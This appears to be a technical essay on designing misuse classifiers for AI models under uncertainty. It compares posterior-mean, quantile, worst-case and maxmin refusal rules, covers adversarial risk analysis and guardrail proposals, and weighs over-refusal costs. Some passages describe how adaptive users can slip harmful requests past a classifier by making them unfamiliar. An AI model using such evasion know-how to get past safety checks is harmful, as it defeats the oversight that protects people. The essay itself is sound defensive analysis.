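Repetition also gives the operator evidence that a single request lacks. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment fraud, describes a cluster of account histories in which people had adjusted their payments after a setback. The median interval was 4.8 minutes in this cluster and 22.8 hours for comparable adjustments elsewhere. Histories of the evasion type dominated the cluster, but that type included legitimate customers whose behaviour looked similar.

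Legitimate users who resemble evaders are a problem for misuse classifiers too. Suppose one user in a thousand is malicious, and the classifier refuses 99% of that user's requests, 0.5% of an ordinary programmer's, and 20% of a security researcher's. The last two rates roughly span the range that Alfano and colleagues measured across different kinds of benign material. If refusals are independent, three in a row raise the probability of malice to over 99.9% for someone who otherwise looks like an ordinary programmer, but only to 11% for someone who looks like a security researcher. An operator who assumed the ordinary programmer's refusal rate for all legitimate users would suspend many researchers.

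### Uncertain parameters and a wrong model

In the band with a score of 1%, the posterior would be too narrow to cover the harm rate after adaptive users arrive. If the operator had labels for 10,000 past requests in the band, the standard error of the harm rate would be 0.1 percentage points, so the new rate of 4.8% would be 38 standard errors above the old one. More data from the old population would narrow the posterior further around the old rate.

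The posterior describes which parameter values are plausible if the model is right. Here the model wrongly assumes that a request with given features is as likely to be harmful as it was before users adapted. Averaging can be less accurate than a single fit even under covariate shift, where that relationship holds and only the mix of inputs changes. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared single fitted networks with averages over a posterior sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive but accurate method. The average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the single fit on ordinary test photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single fit.

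They trace the loss to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their weights are multiplied by zero and have no effect on the fit. Weight decay sets these weights to zero in the single fit, but in the posterior they keep the full spread of the prior. If noise then lights up the corners of a test image, the zero weights in the single fit cancel it, while every network in the average multiplies the corner pixels by random weights and passes the result to its next layer. The same happens with any combination of inputs that stays constant in training.

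A more accurate approximation to the posterior can give worse predictions on noisy inputs. In one comparison, a fully connected network for digits was about 98% accurate on clean images with each of three methods: a single fit, a simple approximation that treats the weights as independent, and accurate sampling from the posterior. With added noise, the single fit scored 70.6%, the simple approximation 62.5%, and the accurately sampled posterior 43.2%. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout mostly avoid this problem because they combine networks that are each close to a single fit. The comparison used small image networks because the sampling method is too slow for large ones, and a fine-tuned language model may behave differently.

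Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression, an input outside the range of the training data changes the uncertainty of the prediction, but the mean still matches the single fit. A linear probe with a Laplace approximation works the same way on the logit scale, so an unfamiliar request keeps its plug-in logit and gets a larger standard deviation σ.

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in directions that the training inputs never cover. It improved accuracy on most kinds of corrupted image. On a linear probe, it would also remove most of the extra σ for unfamiliar requests, and so most of the difference between the averaged and plug-in scores.

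Deliberate manipulation is a harder test than accidental noise. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that Bayesian neural networks are not inherently robust to it. This applies both to their average predictions and to using their uncertainty to detect manipulated inputs.

### Which threshold helps adaptive users

Because averaging pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5, its effect on adaptive users depends on the threshold. An adaptive user has some choice over how unfamiliar a request is. Take a familiar version of a request with σ = 0.3 and an unfamiliar version with σ = 2, which have the same plug-in score:

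| Threshold | Plug-in score of both versions | Average, familiar version | Average, unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 94.8% (refused) | 87% (passes) |
| 10% | 5% | 5.2% (passes) | 13% (refused) |

With the high threshold, averaging lets through some requests that the plug-in score would have stopped. A large enough σ can get any request through, however high its plug-in score. For example, a request with a plug-in score of 99.3% passes a 90% threshold once its σ exceeds about 3.5. Letting such requests through is the right decision if users don't react to the classifier. But once adaptive users know that unfamiliar requests pass more easily, they will send more of them, and the harm rate among unfamiliar requests will rise above its posterior mean.

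When the threshold is low, averaging stops adaptive users from evading refusal with unfamiliar versions of a request. Their best response is to use a familiar version, whose averaged score is nearly the same as its plug-in score. Averaging then has almost no visible effect on the adaptive users who remain, although it has deterred them from making unfamiliar requests. The newly refused requests come mostly from people who had no other way of writing, such as speakers of a language with little training data. An operator who judged the change by the requests it refused would see these false alarms but not the deterrence.

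Operators concerned with severe misuse would normally set low probability thresholds, so averaging should tend to work against adaptive users. The risk comes from rate thresholds, which can end up above 0.5 even when harm is rare. An operator with such a threshold would be unintentionally lenient towards unfamiliar requests.

### A model of the attacker inside the average

Some Bayesians reply that none of this refutes expected utility. The posterior mean went wrong because it averaged over too little. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues developed, treats the attacker's choice as one more unknown and averages over that as well. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, write the probability of harm for an observed request x′ as an average over the original requests x that might lie behind it:

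P(harm | x′) = Σ P(harm | x) × P(x | x′)

In the band with 10,400 requests, an observed request has a 96.2% chance of being unaltered, in which case the usual score of 1% applies, and a 3.8% chance of being an altered version of a plainly harmful request. Its overall probability of harm is therefore 0.962 × 0.01 + 0.038 × 1, or 4.8%, which is the true rate. The operator compares this probability with the threshold as before. If the 3.8% is itself uncertain, again only its mean affects the decision.

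The hard part is finding the 3.8%. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, list what the operator must supply:

- how common harmful requests are;
- what harmful and benign requests look like when nobody alters them;
- which alterations are possible, and what each would turn a request into;
- the operator's own utilities;
- the probability that an attacker with a given request makes a given alteration.

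The first four are standard, at least in principle. The operator estimates the last by simulating the attacker's decision. Each simulation draws what the attacker gains from success, what they lose by altering the request, and how likely they believe it is to pass, then finds the alteration with the highest expected utility. If half of the simulated attackers move their request into the band, the operator gives that move a probability of 0.5. If 800 plainly harmful requests could be moved there, the operator should expect 400 of them to be.

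The attacker's belief about the chance of passing is hard to model because it depends on what the attacker thinks the operator will do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the operator expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by putting a vague distribution at the level where the operator has no more information. Keeping the classifier secret makes the attacker's belief harder to estimate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that when an operator hides the classifier and assumes that people respond to the real one, small differences between the real classifier and what people believe about it can make the operator's strategy fail completely.

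Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. Its accuracy stayed above 90% after simulated spammers altered their messages. It beat an ordinary filter even when the ordinary filter was tested on unaltered mail. In these tests the spammers behaved, on average, as the filter assumed. When their beliefs departed from the assumed ones, accuracy still stayed above 87%. A game-theoretic filter that treated the spammers' beliefs as known did about as well when its assumptions were right and worse when they were far off. This is decent evidence that averaging over an attacker's possible beliefs is safer than assuming they are known. The evidence is weaker for attackers whose options the operator has not thought of, because the tests allowed only one or two kinds of small change.

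Computation limits the method too. With 54 words that may each be present or absent, a message has 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) possible versions, and a language model's input has far more. Gallego and colleagues therefore also offer a version that simulates attacks during training, so each request needs little extra computation. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, develop this idea for Bayesian neural networks. On handwritten digits, the most damaging attack they tried reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. A network trained against a varied mix of simulated attackers scored 97% on clean images and 70% under the same attack. An operator with a threshold needs to turn better predictions into better decisions, a step the paper leaves for future work.

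The rule also treats the attackers' behaviour as fixed when applied to a request. An operator choosing a policy has to redo the simulation for each candidate, since the 3.8% would drop to almost nothing if the band stopped passing. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adds that today's decisions can change how hard it will be to game the classifier later, which the operator is already uncertain about.

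Naveiro and colleagues assume that innocent users never alter anything, which is nearly true for misuse classifiers. Most people who use a chatbot or a coding agent don't know how it scores their requests, and neither do many people who ask for something harmful on impulse. For these users, the clinical argument holds as well as it does for patients, and the posterior mean is the right estimate if the prior and the model are sound. In the example, they send 10,000 of the 10,400 requests in the band. But if the operator lets the band through, the other 400 requests, which come from adaptive users, account for 80% of the expected loss.

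This suggests using the two averages for different purposes. If an operator's other assumptions hold, the harm probability is (1−a) × m + a, where m is the posterior mean for users who don't adapt and a is the share of requests that adaptive users have altered. Suppose averaging over the parameters raises m from 1% to 1.5%, which requires a σ of about 0.9. With a at 3.8%, the total rises from about 4.8% to about 5.3%. Leaving out a would put it at 1.5%. An operator with no credible estimate of a might plan for a cautious upper bound, but could also measure its effect directly. In a random sample of 1,000 requests from the band, reviewers who can recognise altered requests should find about 48 harmful ones, compared with the 10 predicted by a score of 1%.

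## Using an upper bound instead of the mean for severe harms

Two requests can have the same posterior mean even though one estimate is much more uncertain than the other. When missing a harmful request could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands, an operator may want to be stricter with the more uncertain one. One way is to compare the threshold with an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of the mean.

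### Three rules for the same posterior

Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the probability threshold is 1%, and four hypotheses about a request remain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 40% |

An operator using the posterior mean, 1.4%, refuses the request. An operator using the 95% quantile, the level that the risk stays at or below with 95% probability, gets 0.5% and allows it. Under a worst-case rule, the operator discards hypotheses whose weight is below a cutoff and uses the highest risk among the rest. With a 5% cutoff, the result is 0.5% and the operator allows the request, but with a 1% cutoff, the result is 40% and the operator refuses.

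An upper quantile can therefore be less cautious than the mean, because it does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of cases are. With a normal posterior for the logit and small risks, this happens only when σ is above about 3.3. Below that, the quantile is the stricter of the two. Here are two requests with the same posterior mean, scored by a last layer of 129 weights:

| | Request A (σ = 0.3) | Request B (σ = 2) |
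|---|---|---|
| Plug-in score | 0.48% | 0.08% |
| Posterior mean | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 95% quantile | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Worst case in the central 95% region of the weights | 17% | almost 100% |

With a threshold of 1%, the mean rule passes both requests, the quantile rule refuses only B, and the worst-case rule refuses both. The worst case is so high because it uses the plausible combination of all 129 weights that makes the given request look most harmful. The highest logit in the region is 12.5σ above the best fit, compared with 1.64σ for the quantile. For a single-layer probe with 5,121 weights, it would be about 73σ. A worst-case rule of this kind would refuse nearly everything.

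### A bound on the true probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for the worst-case rule when it is used in a guardrail that an AI agent's proposed actions must pass. They compare the posterior to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. The average of the members' forecasts of harm can be wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest forecast is never below the correct one, but it may come from a very implausible theory, so the rule considers only theories with enough support.

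The method ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The theorem shows that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any of the kept theories, for any action.

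The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight does not increase on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory always keeps more than a fraction α of the total weight, and the rule never discards it.

For independent observations from a fixed source, a simpler rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. With enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

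The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has positive prior weight. Suppose harm depends on a fair coin flip, but one listed theory puts its probability at 30% and the other at 70%. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior then swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. Whenever it favours the 30% theory strongly enough, the rule discards the other and the "upper bound" is 30%, below the true 50%. Users who adapt to a misuse classifier can likewise make every listed theory wrong.

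The guarantee also requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee, so the rule discards a theory only when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the rules in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden pattern. The actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent dies if it exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best action, and an action whose average equals the limit is fatal half the time. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible patterns and learns from the rewards. Before each choice, a guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of death exceeds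 a threshold.

Over 10,000 episodes, the posterior-mean guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones. It generally earned less than a guardrail that knew the hidden pattern. The worst-case guardrail depended strongly on α:

- With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at high thresholds.
- With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and agents often died. It usually underestimated the risk of actions that were fatal half the time.
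- With α in between, it performed much like the posterior mean, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

So the worst-case rule had no consistent advantage over the mean. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't hold here once α exceeds 1/1,024, so it may not have covered the settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward.

At a threshold of 10%, the agent died often even with the guardrail that used the actual pattern. An agent that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of dying, so a threshold for single decisions has to account for the number of decisions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

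### Withholding an answer when it raises the odds of harm

A later guardrail from a larger team drops the upper bound. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a model trained to approximate posterior probabilities for statements in natural language. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the model to estimate the probability of a specified harmful event in two cases:

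rise = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)

The rule withholds the answer if the rise in probability reaches a set limit. The probabilities already average over the hypotheses, so this is a posterior-mean rule. Its caution comes from the limit, which the designers are supposed to set low enough to allow for estimation error.

The rule measures the rise in log-odds, which makes it sensitive to relative changes in probability. With a limit of 1, the system releases an answer that raises the probability of harm from 10% to 19% (a rise of 0.75) but withholds one that raises it from one in a million to one in 100,000 (a rise of 2.3). The first answer adds 10,000 times as much probability, so an operator minimising expected loss would be stricter with it. The paper replaces extreme probabilities with a fixed minimum or maximum, and a minimum of one in 100,000 would reduce the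 second rise to zero.

For misuse, comparing release with withholding has the advantage of showing how much an answer would change the odds of harm, which a score that measures only policy violations misses. A request may break the policy even though every textbook contains the answer, in which case releasing it would barely change those odds. But the rule assumes that withholding is the safe default, which is doubtful when a doctor asks how to treat a poisoning.

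Small rises can also accumulate. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the rises add up, the odds become about 150 times higher. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but leaves open how to derive one limit from the other. Its argument is theoretical, and its guarantees don't cover adversarial queries or deliberate misuse by people, which are what a misuse classifier is mainly meant to catch.

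### Whether an upper bound counts severity twice

An operator who maximises expected utility would include the severity of a harm in the loss from a miss. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01%, and the operator refuses both A and B based on their mean probabilities. An operator who also replaces the mean with an upper bound counts severity twice, in the threshold and in the probability.

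The second count is also uneven. With a threshold of 1%, the 95% quantile rule refuses requests with σ = 0.3 once their mean exceeds 0.64%, as if a miss were 155 times as bad as a false alarm. It refuses requests with σ = 2 once their mean exceeds 0.26%, as if a miss were about 390 times as bad, even though a miss does the same harm in both groups.

To see how many false refusals the upper bound causes, suppose the classifier scores 90,000 familiar requests with σ = 0.3 and 10,000 unfamiliar ones with σ = 2. In both groups, the plug-in logits have a mean of −9 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

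| Rule | Familiar requests refused | Unfamiliar requests refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean above 1% | 0.18% | 4.2% | 580 |
| 95% quantile above 1% | 0.46% | 23% | 2,700 |
| Mean above 0.37% | 1.2% | 16% | 2,700 |

Switching from the mean to the quantile adds about 2,100 refusals, but only about 11 of those requests are harmful if the posterior is right. The switch reduces the loss from misses by about 1,100 and increases the loss from false alarms by about 2,100. An operator willing to refuse 2,700 requests could instead lower the threshold for the mean to 0.37%, which would catch about one more harmful request on average than the quantile rule does. The two rules differ more in which requests they refuse, since the quantile rule refuses nearly a quarter of unfamiliar requests.

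Stricter thresholds can make classifiers flag many harmless instructions, even without an upper bound. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested safety classifiers on instructions to robots, including some that only implied the harm. The researchers set each classifier's threshold using 71 benign instructions. With thresholds that allowed one or two of these to be flagged, 50% to 90% of the runs in the hardest category got past, depending on the classifier. With seven flagged (9.9%), 13% to 62% got past, but the classifiers also flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions.

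Because parameter errors cluster, expected utility can still justify some extra caution when the spread is wide. An operator who regards 100 misses as more than 100 times as bad as one has reason to be stricter with B than with A. That operator should state how the loss grows with the number of misses, because a 95% quantile does not specify it.

An upper bound is easier to defend when it applies to the error rate of a whole policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses one to decide when a language model should decline to answer. For each candidate cut-off, the method counts the errors among the labelled examples that the cut-off would accept, computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and rejects the cut-off if the bound exceeds a target.

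An operator could check a misuse classifier in the same way. If reviewers find no harmful requests in a random sample of 3,000 that passed, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of passed requests are harmful. If the operator is choosing among ten cut-offs, the same assurance would require about 5,300 passed requests with none harmful at the chosen cut-off, because each extra candidate adds a chance that an unsafe cut-off passes by luck. This bound needs no posterior and doesn't penalise individual requests for being unfamiliar, but it applies only to traffic like the sample.

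### One posterior or several

The calculation in favour of the mean assumes that the posterior is right. Defenders of worst-case rules reply that using a single posterior assumes more knowledge than anyone has. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, published 1989) starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if red is less likely than 50%, black must be more likely.

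Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information to form one prior for the second urn, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. This rule is known as maxmin. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy five axioms behaves as if following it. Under one of these axioms, uncertainty aversion, a random mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

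This problem arises in misuse classifiers because the prior largely determines σ for requests that the training data don't cover. Suppose the operator could equally well defend a prior that makes σ half as large, or one and a half times as large, for both A and B. If the best fit stays the same, A's posterior mean ranges from 0.48% to 0.53%, but B's ranges from 0.13% to 2.1%. B's mean of 0.5% therefore depends largely on choosing the middle prior.

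An operator using the maxmin rule compares the worst expected loss from each action across the priors. For B, the worst expected loss is 99 × 0.021, or about 2.1, for passing and about 1 for refusing, so the operator refuses. For small risks, the rule is nearly the same as comparing the highest posterior mean with the threshold. It is much less extreme than searching for the worst set of weights, because the expected loss under each prior is still an average over all the weights.

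A Bayesian could instead average over the priors. With equal weights on B's three values of σ, the mean is about 0.9%, just below the threshold. But the data don't determine the weights either, and slightly different weights would reverse the decision.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. An invented case shows how. Suppose 0.8% of requests are harmful, and a second classifier splits the requests into two equal groups. All the harmful requests are in one group, but the operator doesn't know which. Before seeing a request's group, a maxmin operator passes it, because its risk is 0.8% under every prior. After seeing the group, the operator refuses the request whichever group it is in, because the risk is either 0 or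 1.6% and the operator can't tell which. The operator would therefore prefer not to see the group. An operator who considers both possibilities equally likely still has a mean of 0.8% after seeing the group, and passes the request either way.

This is a serious objection to maxmin as a general rule, but it does not show that any particular prior is right. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods leave open the question of what makes beliefs reasonable, and credit Gilboa and Schmeidler, among others, with drawing attention to it.

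*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Passing A is objectively rational because A's mean is below 1% under all the priors considered. Neither passing nor refusing B is objectively rational, so B is a natural candidate for escalation. If no reviewer is available, the operator has to choose between averaging over the priors, which narrowly favours passing B, and the maxmin rule, which favours refusing it.
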